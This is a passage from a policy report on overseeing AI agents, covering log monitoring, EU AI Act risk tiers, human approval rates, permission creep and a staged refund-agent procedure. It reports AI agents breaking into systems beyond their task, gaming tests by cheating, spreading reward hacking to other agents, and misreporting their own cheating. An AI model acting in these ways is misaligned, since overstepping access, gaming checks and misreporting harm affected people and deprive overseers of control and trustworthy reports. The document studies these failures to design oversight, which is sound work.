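Logs let investigators reconstruct what an agent did, including acts that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI could not have found the Medicare breach in August if it had deleted the records from June. But searching logs can be expensive. OpenAI was spending more than 500,000 dollars a day to analyse 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026). At that rate, a month's search would cost over 15 million dollars. Few regulators could pay for this, so they would probably have to require developers to do the searching.

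Random checks would catch too few harmful acts to solve the problem. In the earlier example, the agents commit one harmful act every ten days, so an inspector who read one action in every hundred would find one about every 1,000 days. Software has to pick out the suspicious actions first, such as an attempt to run commands on a server that the agent only needs to read. Even large developers have gaps in this monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that early signals could have prompted a faster response.

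Records kept by outsiders can help researchers see patterns, but they usually begin too late to help with the first response. For example, the entry on the Medicare breach in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, relies on what officials said after they knew about the breach.

Outside inspection would give the regulator information beyond the developer's own account. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models independently. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled people would come from. Reed and colleagues argue that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers can see what a system does and have the expertise, authority and practical capacity to act.

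Inspectors could focus on how quickly a developer notices problems. An inspector could have a test agent try a forbidden action in a sealed copy of the developer's system, without warning the security team, and time how long the team takes to notice. If it took 50 days, the regulator would have a measurement of much of the delay in the calculation, and a reason to insist on a hard limit. If it took minutes, the regulator could more safely rely on reports. The test would have to resemble real work closely, since a developer might tune its monitoring to catch the actions inspectors usually try.

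### Why a firm may prefer not to look

All of these methods depend to some extent on the firm examining its own agents, and liability can discourage it from doing so. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm with minimal monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, but loses that excuse and may acquire a duty to intervene if it monitors thoroughly. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, an operator of a high-risk system must suspend it on finding reason to think that it poses a risk, so an operator that never checks may never come under that duty.

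Reed and colleagues think the temptation not to look is greatest when a company would learn of the harm too late to prevent it but early enough to establish who was responsible. OpenAI was in roughly that position in August. A rival that had never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose, but OpenAI did search, and its findings led to a public apology, a government review and questioning at a parliamentary inquiry into AI.

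Some invented figures show how the incentive works. Suppose a developer is almost sure that one of its agents has broken into somebody's system, but does not know whose. Searching the records would cost 1 million dollars, and reporting the breach would bring a fine of 5 million. If the developer doesn't search, there is a one in ten chance that somebody else discovers the breach, which would bring a fine of 20 million. Searching and reporting would therefore cost 6 million dollars, while not searching would cost 2 million on average. The developer saves money by not looking, even though the fine for an unreported breach is four times the fine for a reported one.

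A regulator could change this result in several ways.

| Change | Cost of searching | Expected cost of not searching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 million dollars | 2 million dollars |
| Waive the fine for a prompt report | 1 million | 2 million |
| Raise the chance of outside discovery to 40 percent | 6 million | 8 million |
| Raise the fine for an unreported breach to 80 million | 6 million | 8 million |
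| Fine the developer 5 million for inadequate monitoring, if inspectors always detect it | 6 million | 7 million |

Waiving the fine is the simplest change. The UK data protection regulator has a weaker policy, under which firms that report themselves can expect it to take this into account. Australia's review suggests protections like the country's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that firms share about a cyber incident. But a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to prevent the breach. A waiver also doesn't cover compensation. If the victims could sue for 5 million dollars after a report, searching would again cost 6 million.

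Raising the chance of outside discovery avoids that drawback. Employees are the most likely source, as the German wiki case suggests, and the Australian review's proposed protections could extend to people other than the developer. But a regulator can't count on an employee knowing about a breach and being willing to report it. Much larger fines could make up for a low chance of discovery, but they might also make a developer that knows about a breach try harder to hide it.

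The last change makes poor monitoring an offence in itself. An inspector can check a developer's monitoring before any harm occurs, and the developer gains nothing by claiming not to know what its agent was doing. The proposed "failure to prevent" offence could have a similar effect if courts treated monitoring as a reasonable step, though it would apply only after harm. Regulators would still have to decide how much monitoring to demand. A search costing $500,000 a day would bankrupt a small developer, which might reasonably monitor only the actions that could do serious damage and use technical constraints to keep its agents away from the rest.

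## Whether fixed risk tiers fit AI agents

Regulators can't watch every AI agent, so they have to choose which ones to focus on. Under the EU's AI Act, much of that choice is made in advance, because each use is assigned to a fixed tier. Many older regulators choose continuously, by scoring each firm's risk and focusing most of their effort on the firms with the highest scores. This practice, called risk-based regulation, has been used long enough for us to see where sorting by risk goes wrong.

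### What risk scores miss

In *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, Black and Baldwin (2010) extended their earlier work on responsiveness to regulators that score firms by risk. The score typically reflects how much harm a firm could do, how likely that harm is, and how well the firm manages its risks. Some regulators use three grades, while the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, used fifteen. A regulator can rescore a firm after one visit, but changing what the AI Act counts as high-risk takes a formal EU decision. Some criticisms of risk scoring therefore apply more strongly to fixed tiers.

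Black and Baldwin warn of "model myopia", in which officials become committed to warning signs drawn from past failures. Officials are safest when they follow the framework, so doing so becomes routine and they miss new risks. The Act's list of high-risk uses can encourage the same habit. It includes hiring and credit, where the danger of discrimination was already familiar. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching medical spending, a task few people would have listed as dangerous.

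Scores can also draw attention away from small harms. For instance, a rail regulator may focus on crashes that kill many people at once, because these damage its reputation most, and neglect common minor accidents that together kill as many people or more. Black and Baldwin discussed low risks again in two 2012 papers, both titled *When risk-based regulation aims low*.

Regulators rely heavily on firms' own controls and information, which serve the firms' goals. When the FSA told financial firms to show that they treated customers fairly, some offered customer satisfaction surveys. The FSA objected that people who don't understand an investment may be happy with an unsuitable one. A retailer could likewise report that customers find its AI refund agent polite, but that wouldn't show how many valid claims the agent rejects. Relying on officials' judgement instead may not solve the problem.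 Some regulators reviewed their assessments and found that their staff had routinely overrated firms' controls by about 30 percent.

Even an accurate risk score doesn't show where a regulator's effort would reduce risk most. In Black and Baldwin's example, a disorganised firm with many sites poses 90 units of risk and a well-run firm with one site poses 80. Spending £5,000 would remove 20 units at the first firm or 60 at the second. A regulator that always starts with the highest score would choose the first firm and remove only a third as much risk. It could make the same mistake with agents if it devoted a year to one stubborn developer of hiring software when a single warning about a common fault would have corrected thousands of refund agents.

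### The banking failures of 2007 to 2009

The FSA was supervising Britain's banks according to risk when several of them collapsed. Black and Baldwin trace part of the failure to a mistaken belief about securitisation, the practice of bundling loans together and selling shares in the bundle. Securitisation tied institutions together and concentrated risk, but regulators thought it made the system safer by spreading risk among many holders. Assessing one bank at a time could not reveal these ties or the concentrated risk, so Black and Baldwin want regulators also to examine how the wider economy could hurt a bank and how that bank could hurt others.

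They don't blame scoring alone. The government wanted "light touch" regulation, and the heads of the FSA and the Bank of England told Parliament that they would have faced hostility if they had reined in banks earlier. Australia and Canada also had well-developed risk-based systems, and their banks fared far better. The crisis is therefore good evidence against judging each firm separately when all of them depend on the same things, but poor evidence against sorting firms by risk.

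### Small errors in thousands of shops

AI agents share dependencies to an unusual degree because many run on a handful of models. Reed and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data may converge on the same strategy without anyone colluding. Breeden pointed to this danger in trading, but it could also arise on social media, where moderation agents might all adopt the same wrong view of what people are allowed to say.

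Suppose 20,000 shops use refund agents built on one model. Each agent handles 1,000 valid claims a month and wrongly rejects 20 of them on average. The developer then updates the model, which raises the average to 25. A single shop would hardly notice, since even without the update, chance would produce 25 or more wrong rejections in about one month in six. Across all the shops, the update causes 100,000 extra wrong rejections a month. If each claim is worth 40 dollars, customers lose an extra 4 million dollars a month.

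Anyone who could add up the shops' figures would spot the change at once. If the shops' errors were independent before the update, the normal total of 400,000 would vary by only about 630 either way in a typical month. But the Act puts each of these agents in a low tier, where nobody has to collect the figures. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA develop its own AI agents for supervision, and Reed and colleagues propose that such a system look for patterns across firms. A consumer regulator could do something similar with its test claims.

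Some harm arises only because agents react to one another. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which adaptive pricing algorithms colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. An inspector who tested one station's software alone might have found nothing wrong with it. Setting petrol prices also isn't on the Act's high-risk list.

### Several tiers in one afternoon

Changing an agent's tools or task can take only a minute. The table shows the refund agent over a hypothetical afternoon in which the Act's high-risk duties already apply.

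| Time | What changes | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | The agent pays refunds of up to 50 dollars | Limited risk |
| 2.00 | The retailer raises the cap to 5,000 dollars | Limited risk |
| 3.00 | The agent gains access to job applications and proposes interview times | Limited risk |
| 3.30 | A manager asks it which five applicants look best | High risk |
| 4.30 | A clerk asks it whether a customer is likely to repay a loan for a fridge | High risk |
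| 5.00 | The retailer returns it to refunds alone | Limited risk |

The model stayed the same all afternoon. At 2.00 the retailer raised the cost of the agent's worst possible mistake a hundredfold, but the agent's tier didn't change. At 3.30 one typed question moved the agent up a tier and may have made the retailer its legal "provider", with duties that take months to meet. The stricter tier is reasonable, because the answer could lead to somebody losing their job, but the manager may not have realised that the question had any legal effect.

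Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, sort common agents by what they do and find the same pattern. Most share a basic design, a language model that calls tools, but an agent that screens CVs must meet all the high-risk requirements, while one that summarises meetings only has to meet disclosure rules. A company that sells a general-purpose agent without ruling out high-risk uses must build for the strictest tier it can foresee, so a shop that buys the agent only to help with refunds would pay for safeguards designed for hiring.

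### Where the Act's requirements fit badly

Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the poor fit to three assumptions behind the Act, none of which held for the retailer that afternoon: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each firm has a distinct role.

They concentrate on the agents that the Act covers most fully, which are high-risk and run on models with systemic risk, and they still find gaps. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but a decision can be accurate only if there is a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing aid has to balance fairness, efficiency and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. The robustness requirement suits agents better because it concerns how a system behaves as conditions change. But the Act treats robustness mainly as surviving technical faults,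 with backups and fail-safes, and an agent can pursue its goal in a way nobody intended without any component failing.

Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce, so it may leave out harm that emerges once agents interact with people and each other. The operator decides which tools and permissions an agent gets, but its performance-related duties are little more than monitoring and keeping logs. Gardhouse and colleagues find this concerning because the operator may have the most control over an agent in use.

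### Behaviour that drifts after release

An agent can also change while its task stays the same. Nannini and colleagues see no legal difficulty if the refund agent only chooses among tools that its developer documented and tested, because the original assessment covered this. An agent that retrains itself on customers' messages may need a new assessment. The hardest case is an agent that isn't retrained but carries memories between conversations or finds new ways to combine its tools. A refund agent that remembered every attempted fraud might gradually start treating honest customers as suspect.

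The Act calls for a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The idea comes from EU product law, where officials ask whether a software update has changed what a product does, raised its risk and put it on the market again. Unlike an update, drift doesn't happen on a particular day, so it fits this test poorly. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the current framework.

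Suppose a refund agent wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid claims when its developer assesses it, and the rate then rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month. An alarm set for a rise of half a point would never go off if the developer compared each month with the one before, even though the rate would reach 4.4 percent after two years. It would go off after five months if the developer instead used the original assessment as the baseline. The developer would need records from many shops to measure such small changes reliably.

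Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot lawfully be sold in the EU. They wrote in April 2026, before the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, so for uses such as hiring, the conclusion will apply only from December 2027. They also acknowledge that developers don't yet have validated ways to measure drift in multi-agent systems. Unless developers find such methods in time, regulators will have to keep some useful agents off the market or accept weak evidence that they are safe.

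### Rules that are too broad and too narrow

Reed and colleagues make a wider criticism of rules that prescribe a process. They argue that such rules are too broad because they require the same steps for systems with different risks. A shop that uses a hiring agent to fill two Christmas jobs has the same basic operator duties as a chain that screens 50,000 people a year. Reed and colleagues also argue that the rules are too narrow because they miss dangers that nobody foresaw in 2024. Their example is deepfakes, which fit poorly into the high-risk categories. The Act's ninth ban now covers sexual deepfakes, but it took effect more than two years after the Act came into force.

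Nannini and colleagues identify a larger gap below the high-risk tier. The EU's general product safety law probably doesn't reach software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does, but it covers protection against attack, not harm an agent does in normal operation. No EU law therefore requires a general safety check before an ordinary agent goes on sale, though consumer law still applies once a shop uses it.

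### How defenders of tiers can reply

Defenders of fixed tiers can point out that the developer of a high-risk agent must keep managing its risks, monitor it after release and reassess it after a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues describe how a developer could do this for an agent that drifts. The developer would save dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess it once the difference passed a set threshold. This is a good answer for hiring agents, at least where the drift is measurable, but it doesn't help with the refund agent, whose developer has no such duty under the Act.

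The European Commission can also revise its guidelines without a new law. Its May 2026 draft makes it harder for a developer to avoid the high-risk tier with a disclaimer. Guidelines can clarify the list of high-risk uses but can't add to it.

The separate rules for general-purpose models fill part of the gap, because they don't depend on a declared use. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the voluntary code of practice for the most capable models comparatively thorough and adaptable. Developers that follow it test a model with the tools an agent would have, allow a margin for error and repeat the assessment as things change. But the four risks they must always assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) don't include a fault that cheats customers in 20,000 shops.

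The strongest argument for fixed tiers is that they give developers certainty before release, which changeable classes would destroy. The 30 percent error that Black and Baldwin report also supports fixed tiers, because an official's optimism about a firm cannot lower a class fixed by law. But how much certainty firms would lose depends on how the class changes. A published rule that any agent able to pay more than 1,000 dollars needs certain safeguards is as predictable as a list of uses, and the retailer decides for itself whether to let its agent pay that much. Firms would lose far more certainty if an official could reclassify the agent at will.

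### Use, capability or permissions

Such a rule would base the tier on an agent's permissions. The Act instead bases its tiers mostly on use and sets separate duties for models based on capability, but each of these three bases leaves out some risks.

| Basis for the tier | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A hiring agent that ranks applicants, however simple the model | A refund agent whose payment cap rises from 50 to 5,000 dollars; a research agent that breaks into a website |
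| Capability | A model that could help an attacker, whatever its stated purpose | A weak model with access to a company's bank account; a simple hiring model that discriminates |
| Permissions | An agent that can make large payments or delete records | A hiring agent that can only read CVs and write a list; access that an agent gains by hacking |

How much a permissions test misses depends on what counts as a permission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. A test that counted inferences would cover the hiring agent, because judging who is fit for a job is a serious power even if the agent can only write a list. But an inference is much harder to block than a payment, and lawmakers would still need to specify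 which inferences matter, which would bring back something like a list of uses.

Permissions are also the easiest of the three to change, so an inspector's finding could be out of date within a day. A regulator would need to check a log of every change. And an agent may do harm while staying within its permissions, for example by paying a fraudster an amount it is allowed to pay.

How an agent is used is still the best guide to who could get hurt and what rights they have, while its permissions show how much damage it could do before anyone stops it. A law could keep the Act's list of uses and add a few thresholds for permissions, such as the size of payments an agent can make or whether it can delete records. This would close the gap that opened at 2.00 p.m. in the retailer example, but it would miss the fault shared by 20,000 shops, because each agent could stay below every threshold.

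Nannini and colleagues suggest grading individual actions instead of whole agents. Each proposed action would start with a risk level based on its type, which live information would raise or lower. For instance, a credit decision close to the cut-off score would go to a person, while a clear-cut one might not. This would work well in the retailer example, since the question at 3.30 would get strict treatment and the next refund would not. They concede that no existing system fully does this, and somebody would still have to decide in advance how risky each type of action is.

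### What would show that tiers track harm

Saying that a risk tier tracks harm could mean that its agents do more damage per action or that they cause most of the damage. The two can differ sharply, as some invented figures show.

| | High tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Serious harms per million actions | 5 | 1 |
| Serious harms a year | 50 | 1,000 |

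Here the tiers rank agents correctly, since an action in the high tier is five times as dangerous as one in the low tier. Yet 95 percent of the harm comes from the low tier, as in the rail example. To check whether real tiers are like this, a regulator needs to know how much agents are used as well as how often they cause harm, because a count of incidents alone could make a popular, fairly safe agent look the most dangerous.

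Incident reports will also underrepresent low-tier agents if developers have to report serious incidents mainly for high-risk systems. Random checks in the low tier would correct this. If a regulator tested 300 randomly chosen low-tier agents and found no serious fault, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 had a serious fault its tests could detect. Black and Baldwin caution that random inspections reveal new risks only if inspectors look beyond their usual checklist.

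Once the high-risk duties apply, a low rate of harm in the high tier could mean that the duties work or that the uses were never very dangerous. Because the duties are delayed until December 2027, the EU has time to measure harm before they apply. For each incident, investigators could record the agent's use, the model it ran on and its permissions at the time, and collect the same details for a random sample of agents that caused no harm. They could then compare how well use, model and permissions each predict which agents cause harm.

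## Whether permissions and human approval work in daily use

An operator can change an agent's permissions at any time, whatever tier the law puts the agent in. The retailer's manager can raise the payment cap, and the clerks who approve larger refunds can read each request closely or approve it with barely a look. The best evidence on how people use such powers comes from software engineers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

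### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

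To find out whether people were paying attention to permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the testers didn't know that. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused. A separate AI model that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers caught 6 that the model missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

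Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The check looked weaker in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. It missed 17 percent of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

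People did much better in a preregistered experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions one at a time let through 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw. They each saw seven such actions, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among routine ones, and people may be worse at spotting a problem they rarely meet. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

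### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how Claude Code's users changed their habits. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

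Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because experienced users may interrupt more when they attempt harder tasks, and nobody measured whether they interrupted at the right moments.

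Watching an agent as it works is also more effective for coding than for payments. A programmer can test a change and undo it, but a clerk who interrupts the refund agent after it pays has to ask for the money back. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, about 8,000, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible. The refund agent's share would be far higher. If it looks up an order, makes a payment and sends a message for each claim, at least one action in three is hard to undo.

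The same sample gives a rough idea of human involvement outside Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of actions, but an AI model classified the actions and tended to detect human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87 percent on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

### Why reviewers miss errors

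Fatigue is part of the reason people fail to block dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17 percent of them early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Because testers failed to block most dangerous commands even early on, asking people less often wouldn't be enough by itself.

Users may turn off permission requests, or the requests may not tell them what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

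For the retailer, a request that reads "issue refund, order 48213" has the same fault. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted, apply only to the exact action, show the combined consequence of the steps so far, and make claims that the reviewer can check. If the returns policy offers a refund or a replacement but not both, the clerk should see that the agent has already sent this customer a new kettle, because the refund looks fine by itself.

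How well people check an AI system also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. If a clerk can approve with one click but must fill in a form to refuse, the retailer will get more approvals than it should.

People don't always defer to AI, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public and people at the US Military Academy made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. The two groups accepted wrong advice only 9.0 and 3.9 percent of the time, and both rejected correct advice more often than that. The results may differ from those for Claude Code because these participants formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's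 advice. In an older experiment that Darapaneni and colleagues recount, people judging pretrial cases were no more accurate with an algorithm's risk score than without it, and they anchored on the score. The retailer could therefore have clerks record their own decision before they see the agent's. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for large refunds and for claims that the agent proposes to reject.

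### Permission creep

Users can also give up approval gradually. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules permitted almost any command. A user may write such a rule to stop one annoying request, without ever deciding to stop supervising the agent.

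*Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, by Saxena, is the source of the story Joshi and colleagues cite about financial firms whose agents outgrew their oversight. Payment agents at first flagged anomalies and waited for a person to act. Over about eighteen months, firms gave them more power one step at a time, though Saxena writes that "no one made the decision at all." Each step had a sensible reason, such as the system's reliability or a newly approved use.

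Saxena, who works at the Responsible AI Institute, bases this on conversations with banks and payment networks but doesn't name them or say how many had the problem. The institute also promotes a tool for classifying agents that is meant to prevent the problem. Joshi and colleagues call creeping authority one of the dominant failure modes in practice, but their source doesn't support a claim that strong. The mechanism is still believable, and the Claude Code figures show individuals doing something similar.

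Nobody may notice if the retailer raises its 50-dollar cap by 25% every month, because no single increase looks dramatic, but after eighteen months the agent can pay about 2,776 dollars at a time. Saxena would reclassify an agent whenever its authority, tools or access to data "materially" change, but a manager could honestly think that a 25% increase isn't material. It would be better for the retailer to compare the cap with its level at the last full review. If it required a new review whenever the cap was to more than double from that level, the fourth increase would trigger one.

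Joshi and colleagues would make the threshold part of the written policy that software enforces, so that raising it could require permission from a higher authority. They haven't yet worked out a formal way to delegate such changes. Their approach also wouldn't catch another problem Saxena describes, in which a supplier updates a model without the operator knowing, so the agent changes while its permissions stay the same.

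### What a test score says about a deployment

An operator could avoid creep in an agent's permissions by tying them to its measured record, such as a public test score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by fooling whatever scores their work. A model's result is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8 percent.

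A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and it gives a retailer good reason to prefer the first model. Small gaps are much weaker evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, and the upper end is almost as high as the 8.0 percent that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored.

An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so would a model with a 4 percent chance of cheating in each. If the retailer's work resembled the one bad scenario, the first model would be useless to it. Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so a careful buyer could check them.

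Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but adds no new kinds of situation. If a model never cheated in 25 situations picked at random from the retailer's own work, the retailer could be 95 percent confident only that the model would behave well in at least about 89 percent of its situations. Gray Swan didn't draw its scenarios from any company's refund work. In one, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

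The score doesn't measure how often a model makes accidental mistakes, such as misreading an order number, or how well it resists fraudsters' hidden instructions. Google's newest models were among the most resistant on Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, so the ranking depends on which failure the retailer fears most.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six advanced models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 percent cheated if the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent cheated. A retailer that tested one refund agent alone would therefore learn little about how fifty of them behave with shared notes. The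 results also mean that catching a cheat isn't enough if other agents can still read about it.

The operator also can't rely on the agent to report on itself. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all of them cheated. When asked about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

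### A record from the retailer's own claims

A public score can therefore help a retailer choose a model, but the retailer needs evidence from its own refund claims before it gives the agent wider powers. On the earlier figures, 225 proposals in a row without a noticed error were enough to let the agent pay larger refunds alone. That calculation assumed clerks notice four errors in five, but Anthropic's testers noticed about one in seven.

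At the costs given earlier, reviews pay for themselves only if clerks notice an error in more than one proposal in 75. If they notice none in a run of 225, that is good evidence that the reviews aren't worth their cost, whether the agent is accurate or the clerks are missing its errors. If clerks noticed only 13.6 percent of errors, the agent could be wrong almost one time in ten and still produce such a run. At that detection rate, the retailer would need about 1,320 proposals with no noticed errors to show that the agent's error rate was below one in 60.

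The retailer has to test its clerks to tell these cases apart. It can copy Anthropic's method by mixing in some deliberately wrong proposals, with the payment switched off. If clerks catch 40 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent. JPMorgan Chase has told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that firms should be able to attribute actions to the agent that took them. Without records that do this, the retailer couldn't separate the agent's errors from the clerks'.

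### A procedure for the refund agent

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Software always blocks some actions and always allows others, and the rest go to a person. Software would always block the refund agent from paying any card except the one used for the purchase, and from changing its own permissions. A clerk would decide every claim that the agent recommended rejecting and every claim from a customer who seemed vulnerable. The agent's other powers could grow in three stages.

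| Stage | What the agent may do alone | Evidence needed first | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up orders and draft messages | Public test scores, and a trial on the retailer's past claims | Refunds manager |
| 2 | Also pay refunds of up to 50 dollars | 100 proposals of that size in a row with no noticed error | Refunds manager |
| 3 | Also pay refunds of up to 200 dollars | 225 clean proposals between 50 and 200 dollars, from clerks who caught at least 40 of 50 planted errors | Refunds manager and head of complaints |

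Stage 3 needs a second signature, from the head of complaints, because the refunds manager saves wages when the agent does more, while the head of complaints has to deal with the customers if it goes wrong. Each approval should name the model and expire after six months, so that the agent returns to the tighter limits of the previous stage unless somebody signs again.

Narrowing should be easier than widening. Any clerk on duty could move the agent down a stage without a signature, and some events would require a change:

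- If the developer replaces the model, or the retailer changes the agent's tools or instructions, the agent returns to stage 1.
- If a monthly spot check of 50 small refunds finds three or more wrong, the agent drops one stage. With a true error rate of 1 percent, this would happen by chance about once in 70 months. With a rate of 10 percent, it would happen in almost nine months out of ten.
- If the agent cheats or acts outside its task, staff stop it until they know why, and delete any record of the cheat from notes that other agents use.
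- If clerks catch fewer than three in five planted errors, the retailer redesigns the approval screen and has staff decide larger claims from scratch. Sending the clerks more requests would only make things worse.

The retailer might not know that its supplier has changed the model, so its contract should require notice. The spot checks provide some protection if the supplier fails to give it.

### The cost compared with approving everything

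Suppose the retailer handles 1,000 claims a month. The agent would pay 850 small refunds and 100 larger ones, and reject 50 claims. Reviewing a decision costs 2 dollars, and approving a lookup or a message costs 50 cents. One payment in 100 is wrong, and each error costs the retailer 20 dollars on a small refund or 150 on a larger one. Clerks catch four out of five errors. The last column shows the procedure at stage 2, which adds 50 careful spot checks at 4 dollars each, 20 planted errors at 2 dollars each, and 100 dollars of managers' time.

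| Monthly cost in dollars | Approve every action | Approve every decision | Staged procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' reviews | 3,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Extra checks | 0 | 0 | 340 |
| Losses from wrong payments | 64 | 64 | 200 |
| Total | 3,064 | 2,064 | 840 |

The staged procedure lets through more wrong payments than having a person approve every decision, but it costs much less overall. It stays cheaper until the agent gets one payment in ten wrong, and the spot checks would probably reveal an error rate that high within a month or two.

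Customers have more at stake in the rejections. Suppose 10 of the 50 rejections are wrong. Clerks who catch four out of five errors would leave two customers without their money, while clerks as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would leave about nine without it. Under the staged procedure, clerks see 150 real decisions a month instead of 3,000 requests, so they have time to read each one. They might not use that time, so the retailer would use the planted errors to check.

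Moving up to stage 3 brings a smaller gain. If 80 of the 100 larger refunds are for 200 dollars or less, the retailer saves 160 dollars a month in reviews but loses about 96 dollars more to errors that clerks would have caught, for a net gain of about 64 dollars. It would also need almost three months to collect 225 proposals. A small shop might reasonably stay at stage 2 permanently. A chain with a hundred times as many claims would gain about 6,400 dollars a month and could collect the proposals in about a day.

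## California's graduated restrictions on driverless cars

A retailer that expands its refund agent's powers in stages can skip a stage, because no law requires it to follow them. California does require companies that run driverless cars to go through stages, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can withdraw part of a company's permission and leave the rest in place. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from the state's freeways but let it keep carrying passengers on city streets. A driverless car has a much narrower job than most AI agents, but it also acts largely on its own.

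### Permits in three stages

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* prohibits cars from driving themselves on public roads except as the state's rules allow. A company must test its cars first with a safety driver at the wheel and then with nobody at the wheel before it can apply to deploy them commercially. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Ordinary cars must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing stage. Heavy trucks, which California previously banned, must complete 500,000. In August the Teamsters (2026) announced a lawsuit to repeal the rules on trucks, arguing that the DMV's process was fundamentally flawed.

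The stage's 50,000 miles prove little by themselves. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would average 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed three times as often would still have about a 54 percent chance of finishing the stage without a crash.

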